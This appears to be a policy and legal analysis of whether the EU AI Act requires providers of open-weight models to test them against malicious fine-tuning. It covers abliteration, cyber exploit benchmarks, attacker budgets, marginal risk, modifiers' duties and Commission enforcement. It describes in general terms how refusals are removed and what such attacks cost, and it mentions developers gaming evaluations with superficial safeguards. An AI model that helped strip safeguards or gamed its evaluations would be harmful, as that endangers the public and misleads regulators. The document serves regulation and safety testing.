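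| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (best open-weight model in June 2026) | Most cyber-capable US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench, full control of the target program | 0 of 41 tasks | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Simulated company network, average progress | Step 17 of 32 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |

ExploitBench gives a model known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets in turning them into working attacks. In a separate test, models tried to break into a simulated network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. Real networks would be harder to break into, because the simulated one had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

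UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks. There were few refusals to remove, so s₀ and s₁, as defined earlier, are probably close together for these tasks. The assessment reports no fine-tuning, so it does not measure s₂, the score after an attacker has trained the model to hack, and gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could do with the weights. The 95% confidence interval for one success in ten attempts runs from below 1% to about 45%, so a small gain from fine-tuning would be hard to detect without many more attempts.

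Other outsiders have tested models that someone had already altered. *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 commentary published by the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy West Point, describes a pilot in which Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 leading models, using a list of 152 ways terrorists could misuse AI. The pilot found almost no guardrails left on open-weight models that had undergone abliteration, which fits the results of academic experiments on safeguard removal. A model that answers a harmful request does not necessarily provide uplift, which the commentary defines as what a model adds to what a person could find in ordinary public sources.

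Outside tests cannot fully replace the developer's own. Unless the developer shares the weights early, outsiders can start fine-tuning only after the weights are public, which is too late to stop the release. The institutes had to limit their tests of Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted.

### Can one good example set the state of the art?

Under the Code, the state of the art is the forefront of research, so a signatory cannot defend a weak test by pointing out that nine of ten popular developers reported nothing better. A single published experiment can be at the forefront, and fine-tuning tests have more support than that. Che and colleagues showed that tampering reveals capabilities that prompts miss, several groups have published tools for such tests, and two developers have used fine-tuning studies to make release decisions.

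*Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, suggested that OpenAI's decision to test its open-weight model before release "may set an important precedent". Their later paper, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, reported that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. The Code's definition does not depend on how many developers follow OpenAI's example, because the best work defines the forefront.

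A provider could reply that OpenAI's test was one very rich laboratory's experiment. OpenAI used training tools that other companies do not have and data that it has not published in full, and it kept its thresholds for High capability secret. Özcan and colleagues criticise the test for relying on internal frameworks without external oversight. This criticism is slightly unfair because METR and others commented on the method, though none of them had power over the release. Still, no other company could repeat the test exactly, and it would be hard to defend a legal standard that only one company can meet.

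This objection works against a duty to copy OpenAI's tests, but it is much weaker against a duty to do any fine-tuning, because the parts of the test differ greatly in cost and in how many people have done them. Removing a model's refusals before measuring what it can do costs little, academics do it routinely, and Anthropic and OpenAI have reported testing helpful-only versions of closed models. A provider would find it very hard to argue that this is not part of the state of the art. Attacking a safeguard meant to resist tampering is also well established in research, even if few developers report it. There are far fewer published examples of training a model with expert data and specialised tools to make it as dangerous as possible, and whether a provider must go that far probably depends on how capable the model already is.

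The Code's wording also leaves some room. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) states that appropriate measures "will often require" at least the state of the art, which is weaker than always requiring it. But the only exception the passage names is for risks that a less advanced method can conclusively rule out. A prompt-only test of an open-weight model could hardly do that, because it cannot rule out capability gain.

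Companies that have not signed the Code pose a larger difficulty, because the definition of the state of the art as going "beyond best practice" comes from the Code, and Article 55 does not define the term. Meta, NVIDIA, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which have not signed, could argue that the term in the Act means good current industry practice. The surveys found no fine-tuning tests by these four companies, so the inference from the Code is weakest for the companies whose practice it would change most. The ordinary meaning of "state of the art" still helps the Commission, since the phrase normally refers to the most advanced methods available, not the most common ones. A non-signatory would also have to explain how testing with prompts alone could identify the risks of an open-weight model, which arise mostly after someone modifies it.

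Secrecy is a further complication, because companies can hardly be held to a method that only one competitor knows about. UK AISI makes a related complaint that, although Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have all reported investigating filtering, their current methods, how they evaluate them and how well they work are not publicly known. The AI Office has more information than the public because it receives Model Reports from signatories. If several of these reports describe fine-tuning tests, the AI Office will know that the practice is more common than public documents suggest, but it would have to publish something before it could fairly hold other companies to that standard.

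### What "standardised protocols" demands

Article 55 requires protocols and tools that are both "standardised" and state-of-the-art. These requirements can conflict because new methods appear quickly and standards take years. Özcan and colleagues say formal routes, such as certification by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), are too slow for advanced AI. In the meantime, they want government AI institutes to develop risk thresholds and documented testing methods. They also suggest that the AI Office's network of evaluators develop methods specifically for open-weight models, so that these models don't get far less scrutiny than equally capable closed ones.

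As of early December 2026, there appears to be no official standard for malicious fine-tuning tests. Casper and colleagues state that nobody has established standard procedures for testing models under tampering. UK AISI reports that an international network of government institutes met in Seoul in July 2026 "to continue outlining international best practice" for evaluation in general, which suggests that even this broader work is unfinished.

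TamperBench and the toolkit by Dombrowski and colleagues are probably the closest things to a candidate protocol. Both let different testers run the same attacks and compare results. Casper and colleagues say that neither fully solves the main problems. Results change with small differences in training settings and with how hard the tester works to elicit the model's abilities. Testers also haven't agreed on whether to measure the size of an attack in tokens, steps, computing power or effort.

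Existing research also concentrates on fine-tuning, although an attacker could instead delete some of the weights, merge the model with another one, or train a second model to imitate it. Testing every attack is impractical. TamperBench already needs 360 runs per model to cover 40 versions of each of nine attacks, and Casper and colleagues note that nobody yet knows which attacks a tester could safely leave out.

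A workable reading of "standardised" is that a provider must follow a fixed, documented procedure, so that it can test its next model in the same way and the AI Office can check or repeat the work. The word can hardly mean "approved by a standards body", because the Act lets providers show compliance before official standards exist. To follow such a procedure, a provider could write down its attacks, training data, scoring and stopping rule before it starts, and report every run, including those that failed. OpenAI's test was more thorough than anyone else's, but its secret thresholds would fall short of this reading.

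Developers can prepare for a fixed test procedure, as Hossain and colleagues showed by tuning the defence Booster to a known weak attack. Casper and colleagues warn that the present lack of common tests also encourages developers to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. A good protocol would therefore combine a common set of attacks, for comparing models, with time for skilled testers to try other attacks. Article 55 seems to leave room for both, since it requires standardised protocols and counts adversarial testing as part of using them.

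## How strong an attacker must the test assume?

A duty to test for malicious fine-tuning needs a limit on the assumed attacker, because one with enough data and computing power could train a dangerous model from scratch. Every model would fail a test that assumed such an attacker, and evaluators would learn nothing about the published weights. Wallace and colleagues therefore assumed that their attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not build a similar model. That limit still allows a huge range of attacker resources. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, noted that customising a model usually takes far less skill and computing power than training one, and expected the difference to keep growing. Neither the Act nor the Code sets a figure within that range.

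### Four possible limits

The Code's elicitation rule bases the test on the misuse actors in the provider's own risk scenarios, so the assumed attacker can vary with the harm. For example, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) pairs phishing with the weakest of its three attacker levels and ransomware with the strongest.

Testers probably need more than a novice's skills, even if the provider, which writes its own scenarios, describes a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, gives a good reason for this. It divides attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers with one machine and public tools, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to the model's own developer, and a novice can download a model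 that a professional team has altered and shared.

The test should therefore assume the strongest attacker likely to share an altered model. This might be someone who means no harm, such as a biology company that publishes its retrained model. METR was not asked to consider that case.

A fixed attack budget would avoid arguments about scenarios. Every provider would face the same hypothetical attacker, and the AI Office could check that the testers had used the full budget. But the unit is hard to choose. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures prompt attacks in arithmetic operations, which puts very different methods on one scale. The same unit would work for fine-tuning, but it leaves out data and skill, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much the need for training data limits attackers. A budget in money can cover computation, data and skill, but the same sum buys more every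 year, so the AI Office would have to keep revising it.

The limit could also be a fraction of the original training compute. The European Commission already uses one third to decide when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. Assuming $3 per GPU-hour and 4 × 10^14 operations per second per GPU, the compute to train a model at the threshold of 10^25 operations costs about $20.8 million. One third of that is $6.9 million, and 1% is $208,000. But a model trained with ten times the compute would then need testing against an attacker with ten times the money, even though attackers' budgets don't depend on how much compute the developer used. A fraction makes more sense as a ceiling, since an attacker who can pay for most of a training run may not need the published weights.

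Finally, the provider could fine-tune the model to be as harmful as its own staff and tools can make it, roughly as OpenAI did. It would not have to guess what criminals can do, and critics could hardly accuse it of holding back. But a provider with a weak fine-tuning team would face an easier test than OpenAI, even though both companies' models are available to the same attackers.

### How the limit changes the verdict

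The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model scores 5 out of 100 on a harmful task as released and 30 once an attacker has spent $100 on removing its refusals. Every tenfold increase in spending then adds five points:

S(B) = 30 + 5 log₁₀(B / $100), for budgets B of $100 or more

The provider has decided that the risk becomes unacceptable at 48.

| Limit | Attack budget | Score | Verdict |
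|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's scenario: one person with modest savings | $10,000 | 40.0 | Acceptable |
| 1% of original computing cost | $208,000 | 46.6 | Acceptable |
| Fixed budget | $1 million | 50.0 | Unacceptable |
| One third of original computing cost | $6.9 million | 54.2 | Unacceptable |
| Provider's full ability | $10 million | 55.0 | Unacceptable |

Every row uses the same model and threshold, but the verdict changes at a budget of about $398,000. A provider that could set the budget limit itself could therefore determine the verdict.

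The Code's safety margin partly makes up for assuming a weak attacker. A five-point margin lowers the highest acceptable score to 43, which an attacker can reach with about $40,000. In this example, adding the margin has the same effect as assuming an attacker with ten times the money.

Real scores may not rise so smoothly. In biology, gpt-oss gained only a few points from specialist training after OpenAI had removed its refusals, so a smaller budget might have led to the same verdict. Another model might improve suddenly once an attacker obtains one crucial dataset. A provider would therefore learn more by testing at several budgets than at one. The exact limit hardly matters if the scores barely change across budgets, but if they are still climbing steeply near the threshold, the provider has good reason to spend more before it decides.

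### The Code's ten professionals

The Code gives figures for only one type of attacker, which it calls "non-state external threats". Its glossary defines these as operations roughly comparable to one on which ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spend several months and up to EUR 1 million. These attackers have major cyberattack infrastructure but no existing access to the target organisation.

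The drafters wrote this definition to address the theft of model weights. Signatories must name the attackers that their security is meant to stop, and must include this group. The provisions on elicitation and safeguards do not refer to the definition, so a signatory does not breach the Code merely by testing against a weaker attacker.

It is still a sensible starting point, because a signatory that guards its unreleased weights against this group has accepted that such a group might want them. Once the weights are published, the group no longer has to steal them and can spend its whole budget on fine-tuning. It would be inconsistent for a provider to plan for these attackers before release and then assume that only amateurs will try to misuse the model afterwards.

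The definition needs adapting because people who can break into a company may know little about training models or growing pathogens. A fine-tuning version might replace some of them with machine-learning engineers and a specialist in the dangerous field. Ten people paid €8,000 a month for six months would cost €480,000. If a euro is worth about a dollar, the remaining €520,000 would rent roughly 170,000 GPU-hours, about 8% of what OpenAI used to train gpt-oss. That is thousands of times the computing used for the 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance*, but €520,000 is less than the seven-figure computing budget that OpenAI assumed.

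*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, RAND, 2024), which the Code cites as guidance on security, ranks attackers up to states that can put 1,000 leading experts and $1 billion into a single operation. But a state with those resources could probably train its own model, and has little reason to share the result with criminals. For a model that could help cause mass casualties, a team of ten professionals with a million euros seems a reasonable minimum for the test to assume. For harms such as fraud, a provider could justify assuming a smaller budget.

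### Comparing the release with what is already public

The marginal-risk argument is that even an attacker with a realistic budget may gain nothing from a new release if an older public model would serve just as well. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) developed this argument into a framework for open models and found that many earlier studies had not shown any added risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that considering marginal risk helps keep restrictions proportionate. Blocking a model that adds no danger would deprive people of its use without making anyone safer.

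For a given attack budget, the provider can measure the added capability as:

M(B) = S_new(B) − S_old(B)

S_new is the highest score an attacker can reach from the new model, and S_old is the highest score the same attacker can reach from the best alternative. The budget at which M(B) gets close to zero is a principled upper limit for the test, because beyond it the new weights barely help the attacker and further testing reveals little about the release.

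The comparison is fair only if the provider fine-tunes both models. Suppose that after $1 million of malicious fine-tuning, the new model scores 50 and the best older model scores 47. With only its refusals removed, the older model scores 36. The true difference is 3 points, but a provider that did not fine-tune the older model would find 14. The marginal-risk argument therefore does not let a provider skip malicious fine-tuning, and may require more of it.

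The choice of baseline is also disputed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) generally favours measuring marginal risk for harms that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but finds it unclear whether the baseline should include existing AI models and, if so, whose. It also warns against counting models that competitors have not yet released, because each company could then justify recklessness by expecting it from the others.

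### When small steps add up

In the example, the older model at 47 may have followed public models that reached 41 and then 44 under the same attack. Each provider could truthfully report an increase of only three points, while the highest score an attacker could reach with a public model rose from 41 to 50, crossing the threshold of 48. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this kind of accumulation, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparison with earlier open-weight releases "a slippery slope". Wallace and colleagues gave the same warning in the paper that supported OpenAI's own release.

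GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* adds that standards can collapse suddenly if one company's careless release leads several others to relax their safeguards at once. It accepts marginal risk as a sensible idea in general but doubts that companies can judge their competitors' models accurately. This is less of a concern for open-weight models, which a provider can download and attack itself.

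One remedy is to keep the baseline constant. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers do not consistently specify which one they use. With a constant baseline, every provider's results would show the cumulative effect of the three-point steps.

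The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, replies that a fixed standard could put careful developers at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. A LessWrong post, *marginal risk is bs*, answers that other people's conduct is a poor excuse for endangering lives, and that accepting that excuse undermines cooperation to avoid unacceptable risks. The disadvantage should also be smaller under a law that binds every provider on the EU market, although a model published elsewhere in breach of that law will still be easy to download in Europe.

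Defenders of marginal risk still have a good point when an equally dangerous model is already public, because blocking the next one will not remove the first. But another release may add some harm, since the new model may be cheaper to run or easier to fine-tune. The Code handles this fairly well by letting a signatory consider other models on the market when it estimates harm, but not letting it use a small marginal risk in place of its risk tiers.

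### Why a result ages

A provider tests its model against current attackers, but the published weights remain available for years. During that time attackers get cheaper computing, better training methods, more data and stronger teacher models, whose answers they can use as training material. OpenAI, for example, used o3 to write the faulty laboratory procedures on which it trained gpt-oss. Stronger teachers will often exist on the day of release, because open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones, by 6 to 12 months according to Casper and colleagues.

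In the invented example, the person with $10,000 scores 40 at release and would reach 48 once attacks became about 40 times cheaper. That would take a little over five years if costs halved every year, or about 19 months if they fell tenfold every year. The computing cost of removing refusals fell even faster between 2023 and 2024, but the cost of teaching a model new skills may not fall as quickly.

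But models also become obsolete. Few attackers will bother with a five-year-old model if a newer one is better in every way, so a test mainly has to cover the years in which the model remains one of the best public starting points. This gives a provider little reassurance, though, because it depends on other companies releasing something more dangerous.

Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for acceptable risk no longer holds. Such grounds can include better evaluation methods, further training, new tools and more computing power when the model runs. The signatory must base the update on a new full assessment, but may reuse earlier parts that are still appropriate. If a published model fails a repeat test, the signatory can only use the result to warn the AI Office and inform the next release.

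The provider therefore has to allow for future attacks before it publishes the model. It could add a margin based on how quickly attacks on its earlier models became cheaper, or test with a larger budget than today's attackers are likely to have. Neither method is precise. Casper and colleagues say that "capability overhangs", which are abilities that later techniques could bring out of an existing model, are poorly understood for open-weight models.

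### Cost to small providers

CaseMark, a legal software company, asks what happens to a research group that cannot fund a six-figure evaluation before every release. It argues that a process only the richest laboratories can afford would protect them from competition, whether or not that was the intent.

The AI Act's duty avoids most of this problem because it covers only systemic-risk models. A company that has spent about $20.8 million on computing for one model can probably find another $200,000, about 1% of that sum, to test it. But the objection will get stronger as computing gets cheaper. If the same training run cost $2 million, the test would add 10% to that cost.

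A provider can also start with cheap tests, as Mougan and colleagues recommend. For example, they compare three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval costs little and gives the model the section of code that contains the flaw. BountyBench is more realistic but takes more work to set up. CyberGym covers the widest range of flaws and appears to cost the most. A regulator might require only HonestCyberEval unless its result, or other evidence, suggested a higher risk. By analogy, a provider might start by testing a version of its model with refusals removed and pay for specialist fine-tuning only if that version did well.

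Proportionality does not always mean less testing. Mougan and colleagues add that EU law's precautionary principle weighs considerably in favour of continuing to test until the evaluators are confident in their estimate. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four approaches suited to open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

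### Creating a dangerous model in order to test it

A successful test produces a model that has no refusals and is as good as possible at causing harm. Someone could steal it, or an employee could leak it. The danger grows with the amount the provider spends on the attack. If removing the refusals costs $100, a thief gains almost nothing by stealing the altered copy, because they could alter the public model themselves. They gain much more by stealing a copy that the provider spent millions of dollars and used private expert data to make.

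The provider can reduce this hazard and still run the test. OpenAI described its method only in general terms, did not publish the altered weights, and used harmless stand-in tasks, which also made the work safer. Until signatories to the Code publish or securely delete a model's weights, they must keep a register of every copy, encrypt the weights and limit who can use them. The most natural reading is that these duties still apply to a malicious version after the provider has published the ordinary one.

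The Code exempts a model from its security requirements if the model is less capable than a public one, but it does not specify whether "capable" refers to general ability or ability at the dangerous task. A provider should not use that gap to leave a model specialised for weapons unprotected. Deleting the altered weights once the AI Office and outside evaluators no longer need them would remove most of the remaining danger.

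Many researchers seem to think the hazard is worth accepting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists worst-case testing of open-weight models, including deliberate retraining, as a priority.

### The loss of open research

Demanding tests could lead some companies to keep their weights private. Outside researchers would lose a lot, because some work on how models function internally requires the weights. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research possible on a near-frontier model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* acknowledges that its marginal-risk framework does not account for the downsides of keeping a model closed.

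A testing duty does not ban publication, though, and a provider with a worrying result need not keep the model entirely secret. Concordia AI and Z.ai report that Z.ai first let selected security partners examine GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A provider could give vetted researchers access to a riskier model's weights in much the same way. Limiting access this way would be a real loss for people without the right institutional affiliation, but a smaller one than the objection suggests.

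### Assuming that every safeguard fails

A provider might try to avoid the argument about attack budgets by assuming that attackers will remove every safeguard. It would then publish the weights only if a version without refusal training were safe enough.

This method works very well for trained refusals. It costs little, creates no specially trained weapon model, and does not require estimating how long a safeguard will last. It may be stricter than a weak fine-tuning attack, which might leave some refusals in place.

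However, the assumption covers attackers who remove safeguards but not those who also make the model more capable. In the invented example, the provider would approve the release because the model scores only 30 with its refusals removed, even though an attacker with $1 million could raise the score to 50.

Filtered training data causes a similar problem. To assume that this safeguard fails, a tester must estimate what the model would know if it had seen the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues could measure this because they had also trained an unfiltered model. A provider of a systemic-risk model would have to either pay for a second large training run or train a copy of the filtered model on the missing material, which would itself be a fine-tuning test.

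Concordia AI and Z.ai suggest allowing for such gains by setting a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones. But they also consider worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning necessary, presumably because without them nobody would know how much lower to set the threshold.

Testing the model with only its refusals removed is enough in two cases. If that version already exceeds the threshold, the provider does not need to make the model more dangerous. If it fails even very easy versions of the task, and similar models have gained little from fine-tuning, a small check may be enough. Between those extremes, the decision depends on how much capability an attacker could add, which the provider has to fine-tune the model to find out.

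## Who answers for a model altered after release, and what can regulators do?

Someone who strips the safeguards from a published model will almost never take on duties under the AI Act. The original provider keeps its duties, but it cannot see or repair most of the altered copies. The European Commission can now evaluate models and demand their recall, although a recall would do little about copies criminals already have.

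### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act does not specify when changing a model makes someone its provider. Recital 97 states that people can modify or fine-tune models into new ones, and Recital 109 limits the modifier's obligations to the modification. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a downstream modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

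Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original provider used. If they can't estimate it either, the guidelines set a fixed threshold of one third of 10^25 operations for a systemic-risk model and one third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

If a company modifies a systemic-risk model enough to become the provider of the modified version, the Commission presumes that this version is also a systemic-risk model. The company must then notify the Commission and comply with Article 55, including the testing duty. Recital 109 mainly reduces paperwork. For example, the company's summary of training data has to cover only the data it added.

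The Commission set the threshold high to protect ordinary businesses. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson says that many European companies modify existing models instead of developing their own, and argues that small modifications should not "unduly" burden them. In its guidelines, the Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the threshold, but it expects the number to rise as people use more compute.

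As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have changed the one-third criterion. A related figure might change, because LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of compute thresholds among the Commission's priorities for 2026. If the Commission raised the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, the fixed threshold for modifiers who don't know the original model's compute would rise too.

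### How far below the line attackers fall

Suppose a provider trained a model with 100 billion parameters using 10^25 operations. A modifier becomes a provider at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. By the usual rule of thumb, fine-tuning the model on 10 million tokens takes:

6 × 10^11 × 10^7 = 6 × 10^18 operations

The line is about 550,000 times higher. The table compares it with larger attacks, again assuming $3 per GPU-hour and 4 × 10^14 operations per second.

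| Change to the model | Operations | How many times higher the line is |
|---|---|---|
| Direct edit that stops the model refusing | No training | – |
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 6 × 10^18 | 550,000 |
| Fine-tuning on 305 million tokens, as in the longest *Deep Ignorance* attack | 1.8 × 10^20 | 18,000 |
| Ten professionals with $520,000 for computing | 2.5 × 10^23 | 13 |
| Attacker with $3 million for computing | 1.4 × 10^24 | 2.3 |
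| Fine-tuning on 5.6 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1 |

Reinforcement learning usually needs more compute than this rule suggests, because the model has to generate many attempts at each task. Even if the smallest attack needed a hundred times as much compute as a result, it would still use less than one five-thousandth of the threshold.

A well-funded attacker could reach the threshold of one third of the original training compute by modifying a smaller model. For gpt-oss, that much compute would cost about $2.1 million, which is within the budget of the attacker OpenAI imagined. But an attacker willing to build a weapon would presumably ignore the resulting documentation requirements.

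Compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is, because removing a model's refusals takes so little. The guidelines leave some room to deal with this, since the one-third threshold is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly. According to the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, they require a case-by-case assessment, with a general presumption of significant change above one third. The Commission could therefore argue that a modification that used very little compute made someone a provider, although that would be hard to reconcile with its promise not to burden small modifiers.

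Hacker and Holweg propose a test that combines a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a check on whether the modification introduces or amplifies a risk. The test would distinguish a hospital that trains a model on clinical notes from a company that sells a version with its refusals removed, even if both used the same amount of compute.

Even a better test would lead few attackers to evaluate their models. Someone becomes a provider only by placing a model on the market in the course of a commercial activity, so a criminal who keeps an altered copy private is not one. *Recital 109 Proportionality of monitoring measures by the AI Office* (ai-act-law.eu) also excludes people who develop or use models for non-professional or scientific research purposes, which probably covers many hobbyists who post altered models for free. The recital encourages them to comply voluntarily, but those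 who aim to remove safeguards seem unlikely to do so.

### Who is left to do the testing

A site that hosts a model does not become its provider. Under the guidelines, a company that develops a model and uploads it to someone else's repository remains the provider, so Hugging Face does not take on the testing duty for the thousands of altered models on its site. A company that builds an altered model into a product may have duties under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, but those rules do not require it to test the model for systemic risk.

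In nearly all cases, this leaves the original provider as the only private party that the Act can require to test for malicious fine-tuning. It does not prove that the Act requires such testing, since a law can leave a gap, as the Act does on the narrow reading of "the model".

However, the European Commission's explanation of the one-third criterion counts against the narrow reading. The Commission says a modifier that exceeds the threshold must assess systemic risk itself because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a large modification will change that risk. This implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of at least some smaller modifications. Safeguard removal is easy to foresee because it is cheap and common, and its effects are well documented.

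The inference has limits because the Commission never states that the original provider must assess every modification below the threshold, and its guidelines do not bind courts. Some of these modifications may also be unforeseeable for reasons other than size, such as an attacker's use of a secret dataset that the provider could not have anticipated. Still, it would be strange for the Commission to excuse the original provider from assessing large modifications because they are unforeseeable if the provider had no responsibility for foreseeable ones.

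The same explanation suggests an upper limit on the attack budget. If the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of modifications that use more than a third of the original compute, the AI Office can hardly expect it to test for them. This limit is high, since a third of 10^25 operations would cost about $6.9 million, but it gives some support to a ceiling based on training compute.

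The guidelines also mention control of the weights as an important factor in deciding whether the original provider or a downstream actor has modified a model, for example when a customer fine-tunes it through an online service. The Commission might therefore treat some fine-tuning on a provider's own computers as the provider's work. If a customer makes the same change to a downloaded copy, the customer has clearly modified the model. So a provider that publishes weights is less responsible for each later modification, which makes the assessment before release more important.

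A developer can also avoid becoming a provider in the EU by excluding the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way". The developer of a hosted model can enforce this exclusion by refusing European customers, but for an open-weight model the exclusion is only a licence term, and people in Europe can still get the weights. If a company builds an excluded model into a product for the EU market, that company becomes the model's provider. It would then have to evaluate a model that it did not train and whose training data it may never have seen.

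Civil liability may apply to some modifiers that the AI Act does not cover. Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who substantially modifies a general-purpose model becomes a "manufacturer" under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive and may have to pay for damage caused by defects. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They could make companies more careful about selling altered models, but they help only after someone has been harmed, and only if the victim can identify a defendant who can pay.

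### Watching a model without usage logs

A provider's duties continue after it publishes the weights. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle includes its use, and the provider must continuously assess and reduce systemic risks throughout that lifecycle. The guidelines suggest combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before important decisions.

However, the provider has no usage records for downloaded copies. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not require downstream modifiers to give the original provider any information. The law firm recommends that providers use contracts that require licensees to report modifications promptly, allow audits and supply documentation.

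Such clauses could work between two companies that know each other. In a licence for a public download, they would mostly bind people who mean no harm. They would probably also stop the licence from counting as open-source under the Act, because the Commission accepts few restrictions on use. A systemic-risk model gets no open-source exemption anyway, so its provider would lose little legally by adding the clauses. But many developers might avoid a model that came with audit rights.

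Measure 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to gather information about a model after release. Its examples include collecting user feedback, rewarding people who report weaknesses, and monitoring software repositories, known malware and public forums. A provider could use these methods to find the most popular altered versions of its model, download them and repeat its dangerous-capability tests. If an altered copy scored much higher than the provider's own fine-tuned version had before release, the provider would know that its testers had underestimated attackers. The provider still could not learn about copies that their owners keep private.

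Article 55 also requires providers to report serious incidents. The Code sets deadlines for a first report, which run from when the signatory learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, such as to health or property | 15 days |

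The provider of an open-weight model may never learn that its model was involved in an incident. An attacker can rename the file, merge it with another model or run it on a computer that investigators never find. Under the Code, signatories should look at outside sources such as police and media reports, and make it easy for modifiers and users to report incidents. A hospital might report that its fine-tuned model gave dangerous advice, but a criminal group will not report its own attacks.

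It is also unclear whether a provider must report an incident if someone had altered the model first. The provider could argue that its own model was not involved. Reporting the incident anyway would be safer, because the altered copy may show that the provider's assessment before release was wrong. The report could then help other providers, even if this provider could do nothing about the weights it had already published.

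Signatories must also update the Model Report for their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities and the tools it can use are unchanged. A provider that has not altered its published model might rely on that exception. That argument would be weak if outsiders had found much better ways to fine-tune the model, because there would then be reasonable grounds to doubt that the risk was still acceptable.

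### What the Commission can order

Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and lets national authorities ask it to act (text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). The Commission can demand documents and information, evaluate a model, request changes and impose fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that a provider can be fined just for refusing an information request.

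None of these powers explicitly allows the Commission to order a malicious fine-tuning test. Under Article 93, reproduced in DATUREX's *Art. 93 AI Act*, the Commission may request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but this part of the article does not mention Article 55, which contains the testing duty. The Commission may also request risk mitigation, but only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level.

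The Commission can still put a lot of pressure on a provider that has not tested its model for malicious fine-tuning. It can ask for the test results and treat their absence as a sign that the provider has breached Article 55, which could lead to a fine. If the provider disputed the fine, a court would have to decide what adversarial testing means. The Commission can also negotiate. *Article 93, EU AI Act* allows a provider of a systemic-risk model to offer commitments to reduce a risk, which the Commission may make binding. A provider might, for example, commit to keeping the weights of its next model private until it has tested them for malicious fine-tuning.

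The AI Office could also run the test itself. It needs the provider to give it access to a closed model, but it can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it, or ask outside experts to do so. Using the same data and budget on several providers' models would give fairer comparisons than tests that each company designs for itself.

By then the weights would be public, so the AI Office has to act earlier to prevent harm. It may get enough warning to do so. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should estimate a model's compute before the main training run, so the two-week period for notifying the AI Office can start before training does. For a large model, that should be weeks or months before release. The AI Office could use the time to ask whether the provider plans to publish the weights and how it will test the model.

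### What a recall can achieve

The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" only for AI systems, but Article 93 also uses both words for models. Withdrawing a system means preventing its further supply, while recalling it means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it. A provider can withdraw or recall a hosted model by switching it off. The provider of an open-weight model can stop supplying it itself but has no technical means of disabling other people's copies.

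A recall would still have some effect. The provider would delete the official files and shut down its own hosted version. Large hosting sites and cloud companies would probably remove their copies too, and companies with legal departments would stop using the model in the EU. People who had not yet downloaded it would have to find an unofficial copy and trust that nobody had tampered with it. This might put off casual misusers, and software developers would have less reason to maintain tools for the model.

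It would do little to stop determined attackers. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. 10a Labs found altered models, and copies of them remained online after the account that had published many of them disappeared. An order from Brussels also has no force against someone outside the EU who shares the file anonymously.

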